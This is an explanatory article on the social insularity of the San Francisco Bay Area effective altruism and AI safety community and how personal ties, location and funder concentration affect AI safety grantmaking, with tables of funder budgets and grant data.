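# Insularity of the San Francisco Bay Area effective altruism and AI safety community and its effect on funding decisions

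## The community, its funders and the claim about them

AI safety is research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Private donors put roughly half a billion dollars into it in 2025, most of it through a handful of organisations. Many of the people who recommend grants, and many of those who apply for them, live and work around San Francisco and Berkeley. They share offices, go to the same parties and sometimes live together. Critics say that people in this network mostly work, socialise and exchange information with one another, and that this insularity affects who gets money. Defenders reply that a young field has few people who can judge its work, that they are bound to know one another, and that many of the specific accusations are unproven or wrong.

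### How the network formed

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement based on using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Some effective altruists fund malaria nets and vitamin supplements. Others, called longtermists, give most weight to the far future, and therefore to dangers that could end or severely damage human civilisation. The rationalist community is a separate group that shares many members with EA. Rationalists want to reason better, and they gathered in the late 2000s around the shared blog LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays there.

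Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, also trace organised work on AI risk back to Yudkowsky. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first to speed up the arrival of an AI that could outdo people at any cognitive task. By 2005 its staff had come to think such an AI might wipe out humanity, and they began working to prevent that. Staff at MIRI and an institute at Oxford wrote most of the field's influential early articles. Effective altruists joined in the 2010s and brought donors. Critics still call the field a "near-monoculture", a criticism Campos and Schiff attribute partly to the rationalist culture.

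Personal introductions led to funding from early on. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, then a small British AI company, to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel in 2010, according to The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025). Thiel, who was MIRI's lead donor at the time, became DeepMind's first investor.

*An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* (ES and Vaidehi, 2022), a handbook for newcomers by two local members, attributes the community's concentration in Berkeley mainly to "founders' effects", meaning that important organisations had started there or had been there for years. A reader replied in the comments that GiveWell, the charity evaluator, began in New York and MIRI probably in Georgia, and that both moved west to be closer to their funders, so "funders' effects" would be the better name. The same reader added that the Bay Area is probably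 the world's leading place for AI research, which would be a good reason to put a safety organisation there regardless of social ties. Both the funders and the AI research are plausible reasons for the clustering. If people came for the donors, the clustering is a product of how the money is distributed, but if they came for the AI companies and universities, even a funder with no friends in Berkeley would find many of its best applicants there.

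The 2022 guide also gives the most useful description of daily life in the network. Most longtermists in Berkeley then worked from two downtown offices. The team behind LessWrong ran Lightcone, which gave access to about 140 people, including community organisers and alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, ran Constellation, which took in whole organisations. Staff of Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, the two largest funders in the field, shared the space with staff of MIRI, Lightcone, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several smaller grant-funded groups. Both offices chose their members, and ES and Vaidehi warned that people who failed to get in might never learn why. Many people lived in group houses or flats of three to nine residents, and two such houses held monthly dinners for the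 local EA group. San Francisco had an overlapping but broader community, with fewer rationalists and more professionals from outside AI.

The places have changed more than the pattern since then. Lightcone's team now runs Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley with five buildings. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (Metz, 2025) calls it the rationalists' de facto headquarters. Constellation still hosts "much of the Bay Area AI safety ecosystem", according to *Open Thread 406*, a notice on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

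### Who has the money and who decides

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at about $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly another $10 billion already in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, which has its office in San Francisco and recommends almost all of the couple's grants.

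Within Coefficient Giving, very few people decide on each grant. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking explains that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This is meant to speed up grantmaking, and one $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. Good Ventures can still decline grants the staff recommend, and it rules out some kinds of work altogether.

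The other established funders work in different ways. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, who make the final decisions, and also runs a few funds. Macroscopic, also known as Macroscopic Ventures, is a Swiss nonprofit that does not seek donations. Its staff find most grants themselves and do not answer most unsolicited proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time recommenders, who change from round to round, evaluate its applications, and the funders then decide how much weight to give each recommender.

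The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was much smaller, but it was the first funder many people applied to. It took donations from the public and had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the announcement of its successor. A panel of mostly part-time managers decided which applications to fund. In *Closing the LTFF*, a post of August 2026, the fund's outgoing lead explained that the fund wanted the judgement of people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it paid for. Applicants were therefore judged by experts who were also their colleagues in a small field.

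The amounts in the table come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a small grantmaking platform, and its staff describe many of the numbers as best guesses.

| Funder | Source of money | Who decides | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | Staff recommend, donors can decline | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | A small staff team | $0 | $250m |
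| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | Staff recommend, donors decide | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Seeks no donations | Staff | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Staff and board | not known | $100m |
| SFF | Tallinn, and Moskovitz from 2026 | Recommenders and funders | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Part-time evaluators and funders | $0 | $45m |
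| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | Its founder, JueYan Zhang | about $15m | $40m |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | Public donations and a seed grant | Panel, then one full-time head | $1.2m | $4m |

Adding the four smaller funders on Manifund's list brings the total to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share is about 72% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. These shares are rough because some dollars are counted twice, when one funder on the list gives to another, and because Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out several very large grants. SFF's total also includes other causes, though *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86% in 2025. The fall in 2026 depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had published no list of the AI grants it described in June. Without that foundation, Coefficient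 Giving's expected share for 2026 is 62%.

A share of funding can fall while the amount rises steeply. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its 2025 figure differs from Manifund's because the two cover different sets of grants. Fortunes from AI company shares may also bring in more donors. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Coefficient Giving's chief executive that these fortunes could add some $40 billion a year to American philanthropy.

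### Concentrated money and closed circles

Dependence on a few donors is an old worry in effective altruism. In November 2022 FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed, and the movement lost its second-largest source of money. Days later, *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding* (Lewars 2022) pointed out that about 85% of EA's expected funding had come from two sources, whose value depended on two or three volatile assets. That estimate is useful as history, but it covered every EA cause, including malaria, so it cannot serve as a baseline for the shares above. Lewars was also concerned that when money has few sources, a few decision-makers gain an outsized say over which ideas get a hearing.

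After FTX collapsed, only one of the community's two main funders, Good Ventures, was left. Todd (2024) estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic AI safety money, and that organisations it supported often got 80% of their budget from it. Todd called this "an extreme degree of centralisation". Coefficient Giving's staff acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that they and Good Ventures accounted for a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and wrote that other donors could correct their blind spots.

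Donor concentration concerns where money comes from, while insularity concerns whom people know, work with and listen to. Either can exist without the other. A single billionaire could hire reviewers around the world who had never met an applicant, which would make the funding concentrated but not insular. Ten donors who gave equal amounts could still be insular if they all took advice from the same small social circle.

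Concentrated funding and a closed social circle reinforce each other in this field. A few large funders in one place give applicants a reason to move there, as GiveWell and MIRI apparently did, and the applicants then make friends with the funders' staff. The closed circle also weakens the usual remedy for concentration, bringing in more donors, because new donors need advice and tend to get it from people already in the network. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that its staff regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks and had helped move tens of millions of dollars of their money within a year. Some of that money went to organisations that Good Ventures had just stopped funding, so the advice did not simply copy Good Ventures' preferences, but the same staff were advising both Good Ventures and the other donors.

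The newer funds have similar overlaps. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons and used to lead AI grantmaking at Astralis. Caleb Parikh led the LTFF, advises its successor and also evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. JueYan Zhang, who runs his own fund, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Applicants can therefore expect fewer independent judgements than there are funders, though this does not mean they will get only one. Astralis works from Britain, Sweden and the United States and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and a German investor started another fund in Berlin in September 2026.

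### One network or several

Some insiders reject the phrase "the Bay Area community" because they think it lumps together at least two camps that have little in common besides their city. One camp is made up of Lightcone and MIRI, and the other is made up of Constellation and Coefficient Giving. MIRI thinks advanced AI will be extremely hard to control and now campaigns for some of the strictest limits on its development. Coefficient Giving funds a wide range of technical research and policy work, much of it based on the assumption that safeguards can improve step by step. Some people at Lightcone think most of what the other camp does is harmful.

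The camps have also had different funders. Good Ventures decided not to support rationalist community building, and it applied that decision to everything an organisation doing such work did, which excluded Lightcone. Todd, who had just served as a recommender for SFF, estimated that organisations in the categories Good Ventures had dropped had access to perhaps a quarter of the available philanthropic money and faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in SFF's round. These are one well-placed person's guesses, but if they are even roughly right, an applicant's camp made a large difference to its access to funding.

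The reply is that such differences always look larger from inside. Republicans and Democrats fight bitterly, but for many purposes the United States government is still one centre of power. On this view, the useful test is how hard the camps fight and how often they back the same things. They have often done so, including on public warnings about AI risk, legislation, and research into how AI models work internally.

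The record since 2022 partly supports both sides. In the summer of 2022, staff of Open Philanthropy, MIRI and Lightcone all worked at Constellation. Funding did split afterwards, but by 2026 the split had partly closed. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, supplied $29.03 million of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended in its main round that year, by Manifund's account. He also joined Tallinn as a funder of Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that Oliver Habryka of Lightcone launched in July. Its evaluators include Habryka, Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, so leading figures of the other camp now help choose some of the grants that Moskovitz's money pays for.

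How finely to divide the network depends on the question. An applicant whom Coefficient Giving has turned down needs to know that a second camp exists with its own recommenders. Someone who worries that every funder starts from the same assumptions about AI will find the camps similar. Whether the network is treated as one group or as separate camps matters little for conflicts of interest, which are personal or financial ties between two people that could sway a grantmaker's judgement.

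### Three claims that often pass for one

Public argument about this increased in 2019, over small LTFF grants; in 2023, after FTX collapsed; in 2025, after the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, ran out of funding; and in 2026, as budgets passed a billion dollars. Some of the critics in 2023 were anonymous.

Much of the argument conflates three claims that need different evidence. One is that the network is dense, meaning that it is small and its members have many ties to one another. This is a descriptive claim, and evidence from offices, houses, staff lists and panels of evaluators can settle it. The evidence is already good for the core of the network, where funders and the people they fund shared a building and the same names recur across funds.

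Another claim, about selection, is that these ties change who gets funded among equally good applicants. If so, some grantees would not have got their grants as strangers, even with the same project and ability. A map of who knows whom is not enough to establish this, because if able people moved to Berkeley for the work, grants would flow there even from a grantmaker who knew nobody in town. Testing the claim requires similar applicants who differ in their connections, or a grantmaker's own account of what a connection contributed.

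The claim about quality is that the resulting set of grants is worse than it would otherwise have been. This claim is the hardest to establish because it requires judging which grants were good, in a field whose central predictions concern events that have not happened yet. It also requires comparing the grants with those an alternative approach would have produced. For example, a fund that ignored everything its managers knew about applicants would avoid favouritism but might well choose worse grants.

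Favouring friends does not always make grants worse. If a grantmaker picks a friend over an equally good stranger, the stranger has a fair complaint, but the expected result of the grant is the same. Grants get worse when a tie outweighs a real difference in merit, or when strangers conclude that applying is pointless and take their ideas elsewhere. They can also get worse without any favouritism, if a fair grantmaker shares a mistaken belief with everyone around them. Coefficient Giving has described a mistake of roughly this sort. Its staff were slow to act on the view that progress in AI was raising the value of technical safety research, and they were glad that Zhang's fund had already been paying for some of it. Requiring grantmakers to withdraw from decisions about friends or housemates would not have prevented that error. Correcting for a shared belief takes a funder who does not hold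 it.

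## Where the grants go, by place

Critics of the network have often argued from geography, because where a grantee lives is much easier to find out than whom a grantmaker trusts. They point out that a large share of the money goes to the Bay Area and infer that grantmakers favour the people around them. That inference depends on what share the Bay Area would get if grantmakers ignored location, which nobody knows precisely.

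### Why people and organisations move there

Ruby writes in *The SF Bay Area* that MIRI moved to the region in February 2005 and that GiveWell finished moving there from New York in February 2013. The timing fits the idea that GiveWell moved to be closer to its funders, because Moskovitz and Tuna had started Good Ventures in 2011. Good Ventures' partnership with GiveWell later grew into Open Philanthropy. MIRI arrived long before any of today's large funders existed, so if it also moved for money, it must have been following individual donors.

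People who move to the Bay Area now have reasons besides grants, including jobs at AI companies. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed AI safety and security jobs that 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, had advertised over three years. AI companies accounted for 645 of them, including 253 at Anthropic. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have offices in San Francisco. But Zurek did not sort the jobs by location, and another 215 were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

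Colleagues are another reason. MATS, which trains alignment researchers in Berkeley, surveyed 72 alumni in 2024, a little under half of those from its first four programmes. It found that 63% of them had met a research collaborator through MATS, and one doubted that the same connections and ideas would have emerged outside Berkeley. The survey doesn't show how much the city mattered apart from the programme, since the alumni also got mentors, housing and an office. Another alumnus valued MATS because it led to a desk in a shared office in London.

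Colleagues may well attract people more than the companies do. If the companies were the main attraction, the safety community would probably be strongest in San Francisco. But the organisers of a recent essay competition asked why San Francisco's AI safety scene was so weak, and offered Berkeley as an example to learn from.

This pattern reinforces itself. An organisation that settles near its funder hires locally, and the jobs bring in more researchers. The funder's staff then find more good candidates nearby, which gives the next organisation a reason to come. This can happen without anyone favouring friends, but it leaves out able people who cannot move for family reasons.

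Some defenders compare grantmaking with venture capital. Investors lose money when they overlook a good company, but their investments still cluster in a few cities and depend heavily on contacts. A critic replied that the Bay Area receives only about a quarter of the world's venture capital, so even that industry is less concentrated than people assume.

Perhaps researchers also do better work in the Bay Area, in which case some preference for it would be sensible. One proposed test was to compare Bay Area organisations with others in the same line of research, for example OpenAI and Anthropic with DeepMind in London. A sceptic replied that the sample would be small and messy, and that once an organisation has published work, a funder can judge the work and learns little more from its location. If grantmakers use location sensibly, it should matter mainly for newcomers with no record yet.

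### The 2019 count of community-building grants

The most detailed count of grants by place dates from 2019 and covers community building, not AI safety. It sorted the recipients of grants announced by three programmes by the areas they had ties to. Just over half of the money had gone to people and projects tied to Oxford, Cambridge or London, and 85% to Europe as a whole. The anonymous author told readers to assume that the count came from a rejected applicant.

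The Bay Area was therefore not the main recipient, although the sorting rule was biased against it. Anyone with strong past or present ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London was counted under those cities, even an Oxford graduate going to study at Harvard. People were counted under the Bay Area only if they had ties there and none to Europe.

The breakdown by programme is more informative than the total. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) ran two of the programmes, and a volunteer committee ran the Meta Fund.

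| Programme | Where its staff or managers lived | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| Community Building Grants | Oxford | 89.5% of the paid posts were in European groups |
| EA Grants, community projects of 2017 | Mainly the Bay Area, with one person in Oxford | 56% to Bay Area rationality projects, 27% to philosophy projects with Oxford ties |
| Meta Fund | From late 2018, four of five in London | Mostly to Oxford, Cambridge and London |

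Each programme's grants favoured the place its grantmakers knew best. A general explanation, such as Europe having stronger projects, does not account for this, because the programme with staff in California favoured California. But the programmes funded different kinds of work, which may be concentrated in different places. The totals are also small enough for a single grant to change the regional shares substantially. Nearly a quarter of the community money in EA Grants went to one Bay Area team that was rebuilding LessWrong and the EA Forum, websites that people use from anywhere.

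CEA's managing director replied with acceptance rates by region, which funders rarely release. Community Building Grants had accepted 80% of applications from Britain, 60% from the rest of Europe, 50% from the Bay Area (the lowest rate), 80% from the rest of the United States and 65–70% from elsewhere. The anonymous author acknowledged that, with rates this similar, the tilt towards Europe arose mostly because far more Europeans had applied. CEA did not give the number of applications, so a few different decisions might have changed these percentages a good deal.

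The grantmakers' networks may partly explain why so many Europeans applied. CEA had advertised the first round in one post on the EA Forum and one in a Facebook group for organisers. A well-connected member in the Bay Area mentioned the grants to about three people there, and none of them had heard of the programme. CEA thought its active outreach had produced fewer than five applications, but acknowledged that its networks had probably influenced who applied at first. It also had more national groups to fund in Europe, and these tended to ask for larger sums. Acceptance rates also differed by acquaintance, which is a separate matter from location. The programme's head had already spoken to about half of all applicants, and accepted 70% of them, compared with 50% of the others.

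How high the 89.5% share of paid posts looks also depends on the baseline. In a survey from the same year, European groups made up half of all EA groups but had 62% of the people who took part in groups and 72% of the new attendees. The 89.5% share is higher than all three figures, but it is much closer to the share of new attendees than to the share of groups.

CEA was more critical of its closed rounds, which people could apply to only with a referral. It agreed that these had relied too much on the grantmakers' own network, which was geographically clustered. One closed round in 2018 made 22 grants worth about $850,000, compared with about $480,000 in the open round before it. The person in charge of the closed round lived in Fort Worth, Texas, but thought the grants probably had some geographic bias, for reasons more complex than where a grantmaker lives.

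A dispute about the Long-Term Future Fund in the same year also concerned the difference between where grantmakers live and whom they know. A commenter believed that at least three of the fund's four grantmakers lived in the Bay Area and so probably knew the same people. One of the managers replied that nobody else on the team lived there full time. One colleague lived in Australia, one apparently in Washington, one mainly in Hong Kong, and one had no fixed home. The manager added that the fund had chosen them because their networks did not overlap. The reply refutes the claim about where they lived, but it does not establish how separate their networks were, since people who travel between the movement's hubs can know many of the same people wherever they live.

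### Was Bay Area residence "a must"?

The best-known claim about place and AI safety funding comes from the 2023 post that opened *Criticism Thread*, a discussion of Open Philanthropy's faults. The critic listed organisations that had received substantial funding for technical alignment in the previous two years, all of them in the Bay Area. The critic concluded that living there was "a must" for getting such funding, and that far less of it reached researchers on the American east coast, in Britain or in the rest of Europe. The critic also alleged close personal ties between grantmakers and some of the organisations' leaders.

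Someone replying in the thread pointed out that the list was incomplete and supplied Open Philanthropy's public grants of $1 million or more for technical AI safety in 2021 and 2022. In this table, CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and BERI is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports such research.

| Recipient | Amount | Place |
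|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, two grants | $20.1m | Bay Area |
| Professors at many universities | $14.4m | Various |
| CHAI | $11.3m | Bay Area |
| Aleksander Madry, MIT | $1.4m | Massachusetts |
| Hofvarpnir Studios | $1.4m | Not stated |
| BERI, for its work with CHAI | $1.1m | Bay Area |
| BERI, for MATS | $1.0m | Bay Area |

The word "must" is too strong, since the list includes MIT, which is in Massachusetts. The list supports the weaker claim fairly well. The amounts add up to $50.7 million, of which at least $33.5 million, or 66%, went to the Bay Area. Some of the professors may have worked at Berkeley or Stanford, which would raise the share. However, the Alignment Research Center, one of the organisations the critic named, had received only $265,000 in public grants.

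That 66% also depends heavily on Redwood Research, without which the Bay Area's share drops to 44%. When a funder makes a few very large grants, one decision can produce a striking regional pattern. Whether the decision to fund Redwood was sound depends on Redwood's work and how Open Philanthropy judged it, which more data on grant locations would not show.

### Newer counts

Recent figures show where people and organisations are located better than they show where grants go. Manifund gives the number and value of grants for 2025 but not their locations. In its figures, Coefficient Giving's 226 listed grants averaged about $1.8 million, while Manifund's own 234 averaged about $26,000. Because grant sizes differ so much, counting grants by place can give a very different result from counting dollars. A hundred small grants to people in Nairobi, Warsaw and São Paulo would greatly change the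 distribution of grants but barely affect the distribution of money.

Surveys find a smaller share of effective altruists in the Bay Area than its reputation suggests. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey 2024* found that 5.7% of respondents lived there, compared with 6.7% in London, 3.8% in Washington and 3.3% in New York. Most respondents lived outside the major hubs. The Bay Area ranked first in the first survey, ten years earlier, but its share has been lower in recent surveys than in early ones. The 2024 figure may be somewhat too low. Elsey and Moss warned that local organisers can raise the number of responses from their area, and relatively few Bay Area respondents belonged to a local group.

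But most effective altruists do not work on AI safety, so this is the wrong population to compare with AI safety grants. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) comes closer. It lists organisations and estimates their staff, about 600 people in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The list does not give locations, but a rough sort by headquarters puts about 250 of the technical staff in the Bay Area, at Anthropic, the model-testing group METR, Stanford's safety centre and a dozen or so others. The same sort puts only about 50 of the non-technical staff there, because so many of them work for governments, universities and institutes in Europe.

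These numbers are rough. They place people by their employer's headquarters, but staff may live elsewhere, and several groups work remotely. A researcher at CHAI objected that the list gave it 10 technical staff when the true number was about 18, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The estimate of 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic also looks low for a company that advertised 253 safety and security jobs in three years, even if many of those jobs were in information security.

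These figures are rough, but they show how much the Bay Area's apparent advantage depends on the comparison. Its 66% share of Open Philanthropy's large technical grants is nearly twelve times its 5.7% share of survey respondents, but only about 1.6 times its roughly 42% share of technical staff. The years do not match, so neither ratio is a finding, but a critic could choose the first in good faith and a defender the second.

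Money from outside the network has grown as well. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of events in the field since 2005, records $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute, $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency, and smaller sums from the Canadian, American and Australian governments. Its conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful, because the dataset itemises about $335 million in grants from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026, and Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that to AI safety in 2025. Still, much of the public money comes from governments whose officials have no particular reason to look to Berkeley for guidance.

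### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 people work in the field, half of them in the Bay Area, and funders give out $100 million a year, $70 million of it to the Bay Area. Funding per worker is then $140,000 there and $60,000 elsewhere, a ratio of 2.3, which looks like strong evidence of favouritism.

Funding per worker equals the number of applications per worker, times the fraction that succeed, times the average grant size. If application rates and grant sizes were the same everywhere, but grantmakers accepted 70% of Bay Area applications and 30% of equally good ones from elsewhere, funding per worker would be about 2.3 times as high in the Bay Area. In that case, critics would be right that grantmakers favor Bay Area applicants.

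Now suppose that grantmakers accept the same fraction of applications everywhere. Bay Area workers are paid 1.2 times as much, their projects need more computing power, which makes grants another 1.3 times as large, and they are more senior, which adds a factor of 1.25. They also apply 1.2 times as often because they hear about more funding rounds. These four modest differences multiply to 2.34, which is nearly the same ratio as before, without grantmakers favouring anyone.

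The factor for pay is plausible. Bay Area Metro, a regional planning body, reports average AI salaries of about $178,000 in San Francisco and nearly $216,000 in San Jose. Prices are nearly 20% above the national average in San Francisco and about 13% above it in San Jose. Technical work also needs more computing than policy work, and the rough sort above puts far more of the Bay Area's staff in technical work. The factors for seniority and applications are guesses.

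Corrections can also widen the gap, so making only those that shrink it biases the estimate. If 200 of the 500 Bay Area workers are employees of AI companies, who do not need grants, the $70 million is shared among 300 people. Funding per potential applicant is then about $233,000, and the ratio rises from 2.3 to 3.9.

### The data that would separate the explanations

A participant in *Criticism Thread* made the same objection about personal connections, since working on alignment can lead someone both to know people at Open Philanthropy and to receive its grants. Testing whether connections or location affect grants requires comparing people whose connections or locations differ for reasons unrelated to their work.

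An analyst could start with rejected applications. A useful record would give each applicant's location, field, experience and requested sum, the reviewers' first scores, and the decision. The analyst could then check whether success rates differed by place among applicants with similar projects and scores. The record should also include where applicants lived a year or two earlier, since someone who moved to Berkeley in the hope of a grant would otherwise count as a local. Data on visa refusals might also help, because refusals keep some people out of the Bay Area for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

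Acceptance rates alone would not show whether funders favor Bay Area applicants. If people far away expect to be refused, only the strongest of them will apply, and an equal acceptance rate would then mean that outsiders faced a higher standard. The low Bay Area rate in CEA's figures could likewise mean that people there applied more casually.

No large funder appears to publish rejected applications by location. The closest data are CEA's regional percentages from 2019, which cover one small programme outside AI safety. Manifund keeps everything on its platform public, so an outsider could try to sort its rejections by location, but its grants came to only about $6 million in 2025. Even a full list of rejections from Coefficient Giving would leave a large gap, because it finds most of its grants through its own research, according to Manifund, and researchers its staff have never heard of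 would not be on the list. One would also need to know which people and groups the staff considered before approaching anyone, and how the staff found them.

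## How knowing an applicant changes a funding decision

Funders rarely publish their rejections, but grantmakers have written fairly openly about how they find and judge people. Their accounts describe several points where knowing a grantmaker can help an applicant and a few where it can hurt.

Personal connections can first affect funding when a rich person chooses whom to trust with the money. Chen's *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* is a conversation with Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, who also helped run the LTFF. Habryka thinks donors cannot easily tell whether a professional hired on the open market will serve their aims, so they rely on somebody they know very well. If he is right, connections matter before anyone applies, because the trusted person brings their own contacts to the job.

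### Hearing about money and being invited to apply

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), a set of notes for a new grantmaker, argues that finding excellent projects matters far more than sorting borderline ones. If a grantmaker's bar is one unit of value per dollar, moving $1 million from a project at the bar to one worth ten times as much adds 9 million units. Moving it to one worth 1.5 times as much adds 500,000. The notes therefore advise grantmakers to work out which projects should exist and then make them happen. They also say that most great ideas come from a grantmaker's network.

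If both claims are true, knowing an applicant may matter most before anyone scores applications, because a stranger whom nobody thinks to approach never has their project scored.

A former member of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team wrote in 2026 that the team had paused an open call for proposals, partly to free staff to seek out projects themselves. An open call can reach people the staff have never met, so pausing one favours people they already know. The same grantmaker pointed out that staff can search beyond their friends, and that even a week spent looking into a neglected area could turn up good opportunities.

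The Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, accepts applications from anyone, partly because its staff expect a meaningful share of their best grants to go to projects they would not have known to ask for (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*).

But an open application form does not bring in many strangers by itself. Until 2019, the Meta Fund, which supported community projects, found all its grantees through its managers' personal network. It then held its first open round and received fewer applications than the managers expected. A year later, it was still getting only about a dozen per round.

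Complicated application forms can also favour people whose friends have applied before. Habryka called SFF's application "extremely difficult and confusing", and Chen, who has helped many projects apply, had never seen a more complicated one. Someone who lives with a past grantee can ask which answers matter and which boxes people tend to miss.

### How the LTFF scored applications

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is the best-documented example of how a funder handles applications. Its procedure was fairly loose in its early years. In the round described in the fund's *April 2019* (2019), managers chose 21 grantees through a mix of independent votes and discussion.

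By 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had a more definite rule, which two of its managers, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, explained in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). One manager, the principal investigator, assessed the application's benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could then add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023. The fund then raised the threshold to 2.9 because it was short of money. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants (about 30%), averaging $34,600.

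When only a few people score an application, one of them can easily change the result. Suppose two managers each give a project 2.5, below the 2.9 threshold for funding. A third manager, who knows the applicant, gives it a 4, which raises the average to 3.0, and the project is funded. Now suppose the first two managers each give a project 3.5, but the third knows of a serious problem and gives it −1. The average falls to 2.0 and the project is rejected. Readers can't tell from such a score alone whether the manager knows something the others don't or just likes or dislikes the applicant.

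Rules on recusal (withdrawing from a decision because of a personal tie) covered partners and usually close friends, but not ordinary professional acquaintances. Managers also had room for personal judgement because they calculated the value of few grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) guessed that managers made explicit numerical estimates for only 5–20% of grants. Each manager decided when an estimate was worth making, and one who saw many similar applications had little reason to repeat the calculation.

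The LTFF closed in August 2026 and no longer takes applications. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, about a quarter of the remaining money, $0.9 million, went to start the Transformative AI Fund. The LTFF's managers kept control of the other $2.8 million, for existing applicants and grants made through Lightcone Commons.

The scoring method is still used at the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, through which some of the LTFF's managers also make grants. An undated copy of the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scale and averaging, with a threshold likely to lie between 2.5 and 3. It also specifies that the other managers read the principal investigator's assessment before they score. Their scores are therefore not fully independent, and an investigator's enthusiasm for a familiar applicant can influence managers who have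 never met that applicant.

*Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka's announcement of the platform, describes a different arrangement, in which each evaluator ranks projects and may recommend an organisation or person that never applied. This helps good people who are too busy or modest to ask for money, but only if an evaluator has heard of them.

### Judging the person

Zhang joined the LTFF as a part-time manager in 2022 and soon concluded that most projects worth serious thought were rejected because of doubts about the person rather than the idea. A manager might doubt an applicant's general ability or fit for that project, or might have vetted the applicant badly. A written proposal is a poor guide to an applicant's ability or fit. A former colleague or housemate knows much more about whether the applicant finishes work, takes criticism and tells the truth.

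Zhang also thought grantmakers were right to spend little time on each application. Obvious successes and failures need little study, and most borderline projects turn out to be only slightly above or below the bar. An extra hour on an application might improve the use of several thousand dollars and still be worth less than an hour spent finding an excellent project. Prior knowledge of an applicant is therefore valuable, because it helps a manager decide without taking more time.

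In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 account, Zhang wrote that borderline applicants were often students or recent graduates of elite universities who wanted to do independent research. Many had shown their interest by joining local EA groups or reading groups on catastrophic risk, or by attending EA conferences. Zhang's description suggests that further signs of dedication, talent or achievement helped an application, and that evidence of deceit, or rumours too mild for a formal investigation, hurt it.

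Some of this evidence is much easier to produce inside the community. A graduate in Seoul may care as much about AI risk as one in Berkeley but have no local group to show it through. But rumours mostly concern people whom someone in the community already knows, so a dishonest stranger can look better on paper than an honest acquaintance who once quarrelled with a colleague.

References let a grantmaker learn about people beyond direct acquaintances, though often not far beyond. In 2019 a new organisation reported that a funder had turned it down because the funder had no one qualified to judge the work, and had said that it relied more on references in such cases. Someone who had declined a part-time grantmaking job recalled being asked informally about applicants, and thought the practice obviously favoured friends of friends. Both reports are anecdotes, but they fit Zhang's account of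 busy people making quick decisions about character.

A careful grantmaker can seek outside advice. Zhang once handled a proposal in a field that no LTFF manager knew, and asked around until a respected scientist in a neighbouring field agreed to help. The scientist said the supposedly new line of research was already common there. In another case, the expert who helped was an acquaintance of Zhang's whom colleagues could vouch for. So even an outside opinion may depend on whom the grantmaker's friends know.

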